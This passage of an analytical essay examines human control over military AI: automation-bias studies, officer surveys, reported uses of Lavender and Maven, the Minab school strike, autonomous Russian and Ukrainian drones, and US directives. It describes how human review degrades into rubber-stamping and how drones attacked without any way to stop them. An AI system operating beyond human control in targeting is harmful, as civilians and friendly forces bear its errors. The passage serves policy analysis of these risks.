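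In Horowitz and Kahn's study, showing participants less of the aircraft or giving them less time made them about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice. This effect is small, and the result does not separate time pressure from poor visibility. Skill mattered more. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

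Judging one aircraft in seven seconds is still easier than supervising several weapons in a battle. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* argues that a fighter pilot rushing to choose from a list of targets supplied by an accompanying drone could miss a civilian aircraft wrongly listed as a threat. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, but the aircraft task didn't cover this problem because participants judged one object at a time.

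The number of reviewers limits how carefully they can check each target. If software proposes 60 targets an hour and a proper check takes five minutes, a unit needs five reviewers. With only one, it must slow down to 12 targets an hour or cut each check to one minute. Kahn and colleagues report that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people did in the 2003 Iraq war. Much of the saving may have come from routine work, but a smaller staff also has fewer people who might notice a mistake.

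Reviewers can become worse at catching errors as software improves. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. Suppose engineers reduce the share of wrong proposals from 10% to 2%, but reviewers, now expecting good advice, catch 20% of the errors instead of 80%. Wrong attacks fall only from 2 to 1.6 per 100 proposals.

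Reviewers' loss of attention does more harm when conditions change. If snow raises the share of wrong proposals to 50%, attentive reviewers let through ten wrong attacks per 100 proposals and inattentive ones let through 40. If an army keeps people in the loop to deal with unfamiliar conditions, months of good performance by the system may leave them too inattentive to do so.

### Refusing an attack and confirming one

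A reviewer can meaningfully refuse an attack only if they have enough time and some information beyond the software's output. Otherwise, they merely confirm that output. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 was free to hold fire, but had too little time and information to judge whether to do so.

An inattentive reviewer is more dangerous with a supervised autonomous weapon than with a semi-autonomous one. The supervised weapon fires unless someone objects, so a distracted reviewer lets a wrong attack go ahead. A semi-autonomous weapon doesn't fire without approval, so the same distraction causes only a missed opportunity to hit a target.

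The order in which people see information may also matter. In both the aircraft and drone tasks, people gave their own answer before they received advice. An officer who sees the label "enemy launcher" first has no independent answer to compare it with, so the experiments may understate automation bias in service. According to research that Kahn and colleagues cite, the best designs make users check the machine's output. Explanations that are oversimplified or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

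Making the adviser seem less human would probably help only a little. In the drone experiment, having the robot in the room rather than on a screen made no measurable difference. In the second experiment, people trusted the most humanlike version only modestly more than the least humanlike. People who considered the robot intelligent deferred to it more.

Kahn and colleagues point out that standard procedures could require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. If an officer followed such a procedure and approved a bad target, the mistake would come from the procedure rather than the officer's psychology, so training in how to resist automation bias would not prevent it.

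A high approval rate can result from either excellent software or careless review. If the software is wrong in 10 of 100 proposals and reviewers refuse only two, they approve at least eight wrong attacks. An army could test its reviewers directly by planting known errors in exercises and counting how many they catch. The reviewers would have to work at wartime speed without knowing which exercises contained the errors.

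### What officers and soldiers say they want

Officers may insist on human control even if people are imperfect safeguards. *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) describes the best-known survey of soldiers' preferences about uncrewed aircraft, the one Horowitz uses to illustrate under-trust. Macdonald and Schneider questioned about 450 American soldiers and other service members who direct air strikes from the ground. They separated confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it.

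In scenarios with high risk to both aircrew and ground troops, 63% preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone. A reply in War on the Rocks quotes the researchers' explanation that troops wanted pilots with "skin in the game". The drones had human pilots too, so the result shows distrust of distant people as well as of machines, and does not directly measure attitudes to autonomous weapons.

Jon Askonas and Colby Howard objected in War on the Rocks that the respondents had almost certainly never been in such a situation, and argued that controllers who work with drones treat them like any other aircraft. The survey gives this limited support. Respondents with more drone experience, or more contact with drone crews, were somewhat more likely to prefer drones, but neither difference was statistically significant. Macdonald and Schneider recruited respondents in 2014 and early 2015, partly through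 other respondents, so the 63% may not represent controllers of that time, let alone today's.

In a later experiment, reported in *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked more senior officers about AI itself, surveying a small sample at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI-enabled technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally strong enemy. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects. Officers rated their trust in each technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to run from 0 to 1.

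| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| The highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
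| Use by a rival such as China | No clear effect |

Civilian deaths mattered most to the officers. Once deaths exceeded about 20, officers trusted the technology less, however much it contributed to the mission. They may have objected on moral grounds, or feared prosecution and the loss of local support, but the ratings don't show their reasons. Some weighed lives directly, including one officer who would accept civilian deaths if the technology saved at least as many American soldiers.

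Precision is the item closest to accident risk, and it had a larger effect than contribution to the mission. But none of the descriptions mentioned fratricide or a weapon that ignored commands. The experiment therefore shows that officers dislike inaccurate weapons and weapons that kill civilians, but it did not measure how much they fear losing control.

The officers' dislike of full autonomy was mild. Average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous technology and 0.68 when a person shared control, a difference of about a third of a point on the original scale. Both averages are above the neutral midpoint of 0.5. Officers also trusted shared control more than technology that a person operated entirely by hand, so they did not simply want as much human involvement as possible. Combining full autonomy with strikes lowered trust further. One officer wanted more than 95% precision from any strike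 system that had no person to hold accountable, which would still allow nearly one mistake in 20.

If accuracy matters this much, resistance to autonomy may weaken as the weapons improve. Civilian opinion seems likely to move the same way. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment with a large sample of Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on how error-prone people thought they were compared with human-controlled ones. Some officers may never be persuaded. One told Lushenko, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is", but accepted that AI would be a big part of the future.

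Officers outside the United States also want people to stay involved. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed 134 officers on Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025, 69% of those they invited. Respondents strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human remained on the loop. Many said they would rely on an AI system's picture of the battlefield only if the system had been tested enough and they understood how it worked. Turunen and Keinonen note that Jai Galliott and Austin Wyatt's 2019 survey of Australian cadets also found that respondents wanted human involvement, and that those who understood the system trusted it more.

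The Finnish officers were much less willing to restrict what AI may do. One survey statement was that AI should be limited to routine data collection and monitoring. By autumn 2025 most answers favoured using AI as widely as possible, on the grounds that limits would only give the adversary an advantage. Different officers took the course each time, so the change may partly reflect who attended. The officers also had to assume that the law allowed each use of AI and that other NATO members had approved something similar, which removed two reasons for caution. The questions were about AI in general, so support for wide use is not necessarily support for weapons that choose their own targets.

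Officers can distrust a weapon and still want their side to have it. This may explain why the Finnish answers appear to conflict with the American experiment, in which a rival's use of a technology had no clear effect on trust. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, Lushenko (2023) warned that officers may approve weapons they do not trust. According to Turunen and Keinonen, American officers in his research also gave adversaries' progress as a key reason to develop autonomous weapons.

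Officers' approval matters more to the restraint argument than their trust, but their answers in a classroom are weak evidence of what they would approve in a war. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. He adds that senior officers may have no choice about adopting AI if political leaders order it, though their rank gives them some say over how the armed forces develop it and train people to use it.

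## What militaries have done in recent wars

How officers act in war is better evidence of how much they want human control than what they say in surveys, because in war they may have to give up speed or hits to keep it. Recent wars include several examples of software that suggests targets and a few of drones that choose their own.

### Lavender in Gaza

The Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published the main account of Lavender in April 2024, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The officers said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man.

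The army reportedly allowed this about two weeks into the war, after analysts checked a random sample of several hundred names and found about 10% of them wrong. Lavender had marked police officers and civil defence workers, as well as people who shared a militant's name or used a militant's old phone. If 30 names in a sample of 300 were wrong, the true error rate was probably between 7% and 14%, so the army had a fairly good estimate. But analysts checked only whether a person belonged to an armed group, not whether he would be at home when the bomb fell or who would be with him.

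If the 10% rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A reviewer who checked only each person's sex would have caught only the women among them. Nobody has published how many of the people listed by mistake the army attacked.

The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Whether analysts made those checks matters more than what Lavender is called, but outsiders cannot observe them.

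According to the officers, the army took some precautions. It measured Lavender's error rate before relying on it, and a person still approved each attack. The army then accepted the errors while commanders pressed for more targets. The officers also said that the army permitted 15 to 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it killed, and an army with that rule is unlikely to stop because one name in ten is wrong. The mistakes killed Palestinians rather than Israeli soldiers, so self-interest would be expected to provide little restraint.

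### The American campaign in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. According to Homeland Security News Wire, US Central Command claimed to have struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and AI-assisted systems helped it keep up that pace. Hehir reports that the two countries together claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in four days, more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against the Islamic State group.

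The Maven system saved time by combining several steps. In the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, a Pentagon official says that commanders used to consult eight or nine separate systems. With Maven, they can use one screen to identify a target, choose the forces to attack it and order the strike.

A military that attacks 1,000 targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, can still have people check each one. At five minutes per target, the checks would take 83 hours, which 11 people could do in one eight-hour shift. The American military had also reviewed targets before the war began, so the pace of the first day's attacks does not show how long anyone had spent on each target. Too little review is a greater concern for targets found during the fighting, and for the reported American aim of 1,000 strikes in an hour, which would require about 83 people reviewing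 at once at five minutes per target.

The claim also leaves out how many of the 1,000 targets software had proposed, and the military may not know. Asked about earlier strikes in Iraq in 2024, one of which had killed a civilian, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in particular air strikes, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Independent.

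This admission is a problem for the restraint argument, because a military can learn from accidents only if it can connect them to their causes. If it keeps no record of which strikes relied on AI, it cannot tell whether those strikes go wrong more often, and a faulty model could stay in use because nobody has noticed the pattern.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Citing UN and Iranian officials, Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them under 12. Other published counts range from 165 to at least 175, with the highest coming from Iranian state media.

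The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016. People familiar with the strike told the Washington Post that the school was on an American target list and that someone may have mistaken it for a military site (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026).

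The Los Angeles Times later found that the military had missed a note identifying the building as a school, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. American doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It remains unclear whether anyone did this for Minab. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

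These findings point to outdated information, which can mislead both people and software. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who blamed human error. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan: one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility, and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. American forces were fatally misidentifying targets well before they used Maven on the scale of the Iran campaign.

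AI might still have contributed by proposing the building from old data or by moving it up a list that people had compiled. An expert in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) said that an AI error was possible but hard to establish without knowing what intelligence went into the system and how it generated targets. Another pointed out that AI models sometimes change a digit or invent something. A wrong digit in the coordinates seems unlikely here, because the missile hit a building that was already on the target list.

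AI could also have contributed to the strike without making any error, if the pace it allowed left analysts less time to look for the note. That explanation fits the known facts, but nobody has shown that analysts were short of time. The same technology might have prevented the strike if it had been used to search old files for the word "school", which software can do faster than any analyst.

A person approved the strike, so Minab is a warning about human approval as well as about AI. Commanders can approve a target carefully and still be wrong if everything on their screen comes from the same outdated record. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The Pentagon revised its doctrine in April, weeks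 after the strike, but still left room for complete autonomy.

### Drones that finish an attack alone

In Ukraine, software has taken over part of the attack, mainly because jamming cuts the pilot's link to the drone. Last-mile autonomy spread to short-range Ukrainian attack drones in 2025 and to longer-range fixed-wing ones in 2026, according to the website Trench Art.

*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the American research organisation CSIS, says that autonomous navigation makes a drone strike three to four times more likely to succeed. If that is right, an army whose piloted drones hit 15 targets in 100 attempts could expect 45 to 60 hits with people still choosing every target. That would leave much less room for machine target selection to improve results, at least where a person can find the target first. This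 may be the best military reason to stop at last-mile autonomy.

The same study reports that software can recognise a target from about one kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres, and from up to two kilometres in ideal conditions. The longer range helps the drone get past jammers near the target, but it also lengthens the time in which nobody can call off the attack.

### The Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia

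On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a cheap plywood attack drone, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. A New York Times investigation reported in August that the drone had been choosing its own target.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that Ukrainian officials and experts had examined the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians and of other Molniyas that hit the city. Reporters photographed two unexploded drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the fatal one.

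| Evidence | Where it comes from | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A camera but no control antenna | Wreckage, including the two drones shown to reporters | Nobody steered the drone by radio |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | Ukrainian officials and experts | The same |
| An Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer costing a few hundred dollars | Reporters' photographs, which Nvidia confirmed | The drone could analyse images on board |
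| Stored pictures of the terrain | Ukrainian experts who read the unencrypted computer | The drone could find its way without satellites |
| Code listing types of object to attack | The same experts | The drone chose its final target |

The first four items would also fit a drone that flew to a fixed point by comparing the ground with its stored pictures. Only the code shows that the software selected a target, and the only public account of what the code contains comes from the Ukrainian experts. They have an obvious interest in the case, but their account is detailed, and Nvidia's confirmation supports the part that an outsider could check.

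In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Kateryna Bondar of CSIS describes an attack as the first documented case of a Russian drone with target-selection software killing civilians. The operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station, where the software was supposed to pick an object, probably a propane tank. The operators gave up any chance to stop the attack, but people still made much of the decision. One could even argue that the tanks at a named petrol station are a specific group of targets, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the American definition.

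The drone failed to get around a building near the station and hit a wall. The deaths therefore appear to have come from a navigation failure rather than a mistake about the target. Because the intended target was also civilian, the attack is little evidence of how well the software recognises objects.

Russia seems to have accepted this level of reliability. Ukrainian officials said that some of the AI-equipped drones in the attack did not explode. When a drone is this cheap, an army can send six and expect several to fail. A mistake in Zaporizhzhia was also very unlikely to hit Russian troops, because the city is on the Ukrainian side of the front. Local air-defence officials say that Russia used petrol pumps, propane tanks and recruitment centres as targets in these trials, according to La Nación's *Rusia prueba en Ucrania drones con IA*. Nobody outside Russia knows why it chose them,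 but they are easy to recognise and do not move, which would suit a test of immature software.

The trials had begun in May, and Russia expanded them quickly. *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia* (Levytska, 2026) quotes Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on electronic warfare, describing mass use in the city three days before the fatal attack. On 7 July he said AI-equipped Molniyas were appearing on every front, according to NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). In September he was still describing rapid growth.

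Russia did show caution about one risk, the capture of its technology. Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that a Molniya shot down over Zaporizhzhia had a separate circuit to blow it up if anyone opened the cover. But the computers investigators recovered were not encrypted, which should make it easier for Ukraine to design patterns that deceive the drones.

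### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Ukraine has tested similar weapons in Russian-occupied Crimea. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, told The New York Times that Ukraine had been testing a fully autonomous system there for several months. He said the targets were fuel depots and military equipment, and that no civilians had died.

The case rests on Fedorov's word. He was in a position to know, but he had a reason to present the tests as careful, and accounts of the interview mention no wreckage, video or number of flights. Even if there were 50 flights and none killed a civilian, the chance of a flight doing so could still be as high as about 6%. Ukrainian officials also might not hear of every death in territory Russia controls.

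If Fedorov's description is accurate, Ukraine limited both the area and the type of target. Fuel tanks are large and stay in one place, and Ukraine has few troops in Crimea to hit by mistake. Those limits reduce the risk of fratricide and make the software's task easier. They protect civilians less reliably, because people work at fuel depots and drive past military vehicles.

### The "Terminator" drones

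Ukraine may have given drones even more freedom in a 2024 test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. Matthew Sparkes reported the test in New Scientist on 10 June 2026. His source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, founder of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

Glavcom's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні* and Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) both summarise his account:

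1. A crew launched ten quadcopters towards a set part of the front line.
2. The drones flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to a fully autonomous setting called "Terminator mode".
3. They searched the area and attacked whatever their software recognised. The crew had no video and no means of stopping them.
4. Piloted drones later inspected the area and found what Kokhanovskyy described as "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

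No recording of the attack exists, so the deaths were inferred from what the piloted drones' cameras showed afterwards. The area was on an active front, so other weapons might have killed the soldiers. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv has not confirmed the test. A company founder also benefits from a report that his product worked, though admitting to a use that government policy forbids is against his interests.

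People decided only where and when the drones would search. That did limit the attack, because ten quadcopters with small batteries can't go far or stay up for long. But within the area, Kokhanovskyy said, "Everything it sees will be killed". A wounded soldier, a medic or a Ukrainian scout would have depended on the software to distinguish them from legitimate targets, which this instruction did not require.

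Ukraine did not repeat the test on a large scale. Kokhanovskyy said this was because the defence ministry bans full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, a Ukrainian drone officer who had no part in the test, told New Scientist that his unit always keeps an operator in control because of international law and the danger to civilians.

The scope of the ban is uncertain. Glavcom describes it as covering the final stage of any attack, while Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous targeting of people. A ban that covers only people would permit tests against fuel depots in Crimea, but one that covers any attack would need an exception for them. Officials are discussing with defence companies whether to relax the rules, and Kokhanovskyy attributes their interest to AI's growing abilities.

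His company, Aero Center, had taken a firmer public position in March, when it and every other Ukrainian drone maker that spoke to Military Times said they always leave the final decision to a human operator. That may be true of the drones they sell, but "always" is hard to reconcile with the 2024 test.

### Whether fear of accidents was the reason

Each of these militaries kept some decisions for people, though the decisions differed widely.

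| Case | What people still decided | Other limits on record | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lavender | Whether to attack each person | A check of several hundred names before wide use | Legal duty to verify targets |
| American strikes on Iran | Whether to strike each target | Review of targets before the war | Commanders' duty to distinguish military from civilian objects |
| Russian Molniya | Which site to attack | None known | None known |
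| Ukrainian tests in Crimea | Area and type of target | Reported use only against fuel depots and military equipment | None reported |
| "Terminator" test | Area and time | Ten drones, no large-scale repeat | Defence ministry ban |

The last column does not include fratricide, hacking or weapons that ignore commands. The public reasons were the law and the safety of civilians. The Ukrainian drone makers came closest to citing accident risk, since they kept an operator to prevent recognition software's errors from killing civilians, but they did not describe the harm as one to their own forces.

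Ukraine has selfish reasons to avoid targeting mistakes. It fights mostly on its own territory, where a drone that picks the wrong vehicle may kill Ukrainian soldiers or civilians, and it depends on foreign governments that care about civilian deaths. Russia has less reason to avoid such mistakes, because it sends its Molniya drones into cities full of people it is already attacking. If both armies acted out of self-interest, Ukraine would show more restraint than Russia, which is roughly what has happened. Ukraine taking the law more seriously could also explain the difference.

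An army may also look cautious because it cannot yet build a weapon in quantity, whatever its motives. In Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026), Beskrestnov says that Ukraine began using AI to search for targets before Russia did and has prototypes of AI-driven drones, but has no comparably cheap drone to put the technology on. Ukrainian specialists have concentrated on finding hidden targets in reconnaissance images.

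He also expects the pressure to grow. As jamming spreads, drones on long flights won't be able to rely on satellite navigation, and he describes telling one to fly in a certain direction and attack the first warehouse it sees. The army would then adopt machine selection because it could not find the target without it, and last-mile autonomy would no longer be an adequate substitute.

Anthony King, a war scholar at the University of Exeter, is more optimistic. According to Glavcom's summary, he argues that human control is still more effective as well as more ethical. That is plausible for most attacks, given how much homing software alone improves a piloted drone's chances of success. Ukraine did not expand the "Terminator" test, but this only weakly supports his view, because the ministry's ban would have stopped even a successful weapon.

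### What observers cannot measure

Nobody outside the armed forces knows how many autonomous attacks have taken place. Beskrestnov says that Ukraine shoots down 30,000 Molniyas a month. Euromaidan Press reports up to ten launches a day in the Zaporizhzhia direction, or about 300 a month. The first figure covers the whole front, but Russia tries out its newest drones in the Zaporizhzhia direction, so it seems unlikely that the area receives only 1% of the Molniyas. Neither figure separates AI-equipped drones from ordinary ones, so an accident rate cannot be calculated.

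The known cases are also unrepresentative. Drones that failed are more likely to leave wreckage that can be studied, because a drone that explodes as intended destroys much of its computer. The two that reporters photographed were duds. Press events are biased towards successes, since makers have little reason to announce a test in which their drones attacked the wrong target.

Secrecy explains only part of this ignorance. Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon that flies without a data link may leave no video and no operator's log. The crew in the "Terminator" test could count the dead afterwards but could not learn how the software had classified them, or what else it had nearly attacked. An army in that position may not find out about its own near misses, which are the least harmful warnings it could get.

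Even complete records of autonomous attacks would not show whether machines had done better or worse than people, unless they could be compared with similar attacks in which a pilot chose the target, against similar targets and under the same jamming. Ukraine could probably make this comparison but has not published one. In Zaporizhzhia, a pilot with a working video link might have seen the people at the petrol station and turned away, or might have steered around the building, hit the propane tanks and killed more than three people.

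## What rules, doctrine and purchases show about the wish for control

Armed forces publish little about autonomous attacks, so their rules and purchases are some of the best evidence of what they want. But officials write rules partly for the public, and may promise more control than soldiers exercise in a war. Purchases are harder to fake because they cost money, although a military can reject a weapon for reasons unrelated to control.

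### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its aim in 2012, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, was "to minimize the probability and consequences of failures" that could lead to unintended engagements. That aim is close to the restraint argument because it addresses weapons that go wrong rather than the morality of letting machines kill.

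The directive is not fully independent evidence for that argument, because scholars who argue that militaries should fear accidents helped write it. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the 2012 version, and Michael Horowitz ran the office responsible for the 2023 revision. Still, the Pentagon's leaders signed both versions.

The Department of Defense's 2023 directive defines "minimize" as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and adds that this does not mean avoiding risk by never attacking. An army that accepts four extra wrong engagements in return for 30 extra hits could comply. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable failure rate, so officials could tolerate more failures in a desperate war without amending it.

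Under these requirements, developers must test a weapon against enemies who adapt and use countermeasures. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask an operator for more input. This limits how long a failure lasts and how far it can reach, two of the factors in Scharre's damage potential. Displays must also make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. Such a display might have helped the officer who, in 2003, did not realise that readying a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode would make it launch.

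Two of the testing rules are in tension. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. After any change, testers must check that the critical safety features still work. A thorough check of a retrained model could take tens of thousands of new trials. The directive encourages automated testing and simulation, which are faster but less realistic.

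### Judgment without approving every shot

In its best-known phrase, the directive requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before an attack, by choosing the area, the time and the type of target. The phrase can't mean that a person must approve each shot, because the same document defines autonomous weapons as ones that attack without further input from an operator, and then explains how to get them approved. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term with no fixed level that fits every situation.

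Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" and does not cover early scientific research, Breaking Defense reported.

Instead of banning weapons, the directive makes senior officials take responsibility for them. Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. A substantially different algorithm, target set or operating environment can require a new review. Many weapons are exempt, though, as these examples show:

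| System | Status under the 2023 directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile fired at a radar the pilot chose | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that can only follow its pilot's target after the link fails | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx defending a crewed ship from missiles | Supervised, defensive, aimed at objects | No |
| Supervised gun that selects people as targets | Autonomous | Yes |
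| Drone that finds a new target after the link fails | Autonomous | Yes |
| New munition that hunts for radars over a wide area, like the Harpy | Autonomous | Yes |
| Maven, when it proposes targets for people to approve | Not a weapon system | Directive does not apply |

The directive exempts supervised defences because they may have to stop attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one at a time. But the Patriot was a defence of this kind, and its mistakes in 2003 are the clearest case of automation contributing to the deaths of friendly aircrew. The directive is therefore most lenient about the weapons with the worst record of fratricide, though they must still be tested. Offensive autonomous weapons may have had no similar accidents only because militaries have used few of them near their own troops.

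The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles to be designed so that they would not choose new targets if they lost communications. The 2023 text omits this rule, although jamming was making lost communications common. The practical difference may be small, because a drone designed to choose new targets counts as autonomous under both versions.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the directive's senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The review is therefore easiest to waive in wartime, when the pressure to drop human control is greatest.

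Outside readers disagreed about the 2023 revision. Human Rights Watch (2023) said that it did not radically change the original and was an inadequate response to the risks. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought it seemed designed to make such weapons easier to bring into service. Horowitz called the changes relatively minor. All three could be right, since a clearer route to approval makes a weapon easier to buy even if the standards stay the same. The Pentagon does not publish a list of the weapons it has approved or refused, so outsiders cannot tell whether the review has ever stopped one.

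### The memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. On 24 July Tan was still discussing what the update should contain. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version.

The memorandum also orders a yearly review of the directive. The Pentagon could use these reviews to tighten its rules soon after an accident, but it could also use them to relax the rules.

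The White House wants both faster adoption of AI and more control over it. In the memorandum, it tells national security agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to AI and criticizes "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations. It also requires that the systems they adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Robustness includes maintaining performance outside the intended operating conditions, where trained models tend to fail. Controllability means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and take corrective action as needed.

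A supervised weapon such as the Phalanx could meet this definition of controllability, but a Harpy in flight could not if the definition applies to each weapon separately. Officials could argue, however, that they control such a munition by studying the results of one attack and correcting the software before the next. That interpretation would allow weapons that nobody can stop after launch.

Critics doubt that the safeguards mean much. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the American privacy organisation EPIC accuses the memorandum of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. That criticism is mostly about surveillance and privacy, and a government could be careless about those while still caring a great deal about whether its missiles work.

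The memorandum also covers a different loss of control, in which a supplier switches off or alters a system that troops depend on. It requires agencies to ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company or adversary can do this. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai cites the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, which linked this clause directly to the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic.

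### The targeting doctrine and official assurances

Two months before the memorandum, the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets. Most attention went to a sentence saying that future war may require "completely autonomous systems", but the passages around it are less dramatic. NDTV reports that the doctrine describes a shift from systems in which a person initiates each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". This shift would move people from in the loop to on the loop without removing them.

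The doctrine also warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It says that depending on AI alone creates "serious moral and legal dilemmas", and it calls for clear ethical guidelines but supplies none. An appendix on earlier attempts to automate targeting adds that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders stay responsible for what happens in their area, whatever tools they use.

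The reasons for autonomy and for caution match the two arguments about restraint. The case for autonomy rests on the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries, which fits the rival argument. The case for caution is partly moral and legal, but its warning about over-reliance concerns error. The doctrine is a forecast of what the armed forces "may" need, so it shows that planners take full autonomy seriously but not that anyone has ordered it.

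Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing current practice, which does not contradict a forecast or commit commanders to avoiding supervised weapons in future. The statement is also limited because the official did not define "critical", and because older automatic defences such as the Phalanx can select targets without using what most people would call AI.

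### A new command and a larger budget

The Pentagon's budget request suggests that it wants autonomous vehicles quickly. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which replaced the Replicator drone programme, began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million. The request for the 2027 fiscal year was about $54 billion, or 240 times as much, though Congress had not approved it. Most uncrewed vehicles do not choose their own targets, so the figure is a poor measure of demand for weapons that do.

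On 30 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to start operating. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January. A new command of this type needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not act.

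The command's approved mission is to build uncrewed forces that are large, adaptable and cheap enough to win "the cost exchange". The version Vincent quotes does not mention human control or accident prevention. The omission is weak evidence of indifference to either, because a one-sentence mission rarely covers safety, and Directive 3000.09 would still apply to the command's weapons.

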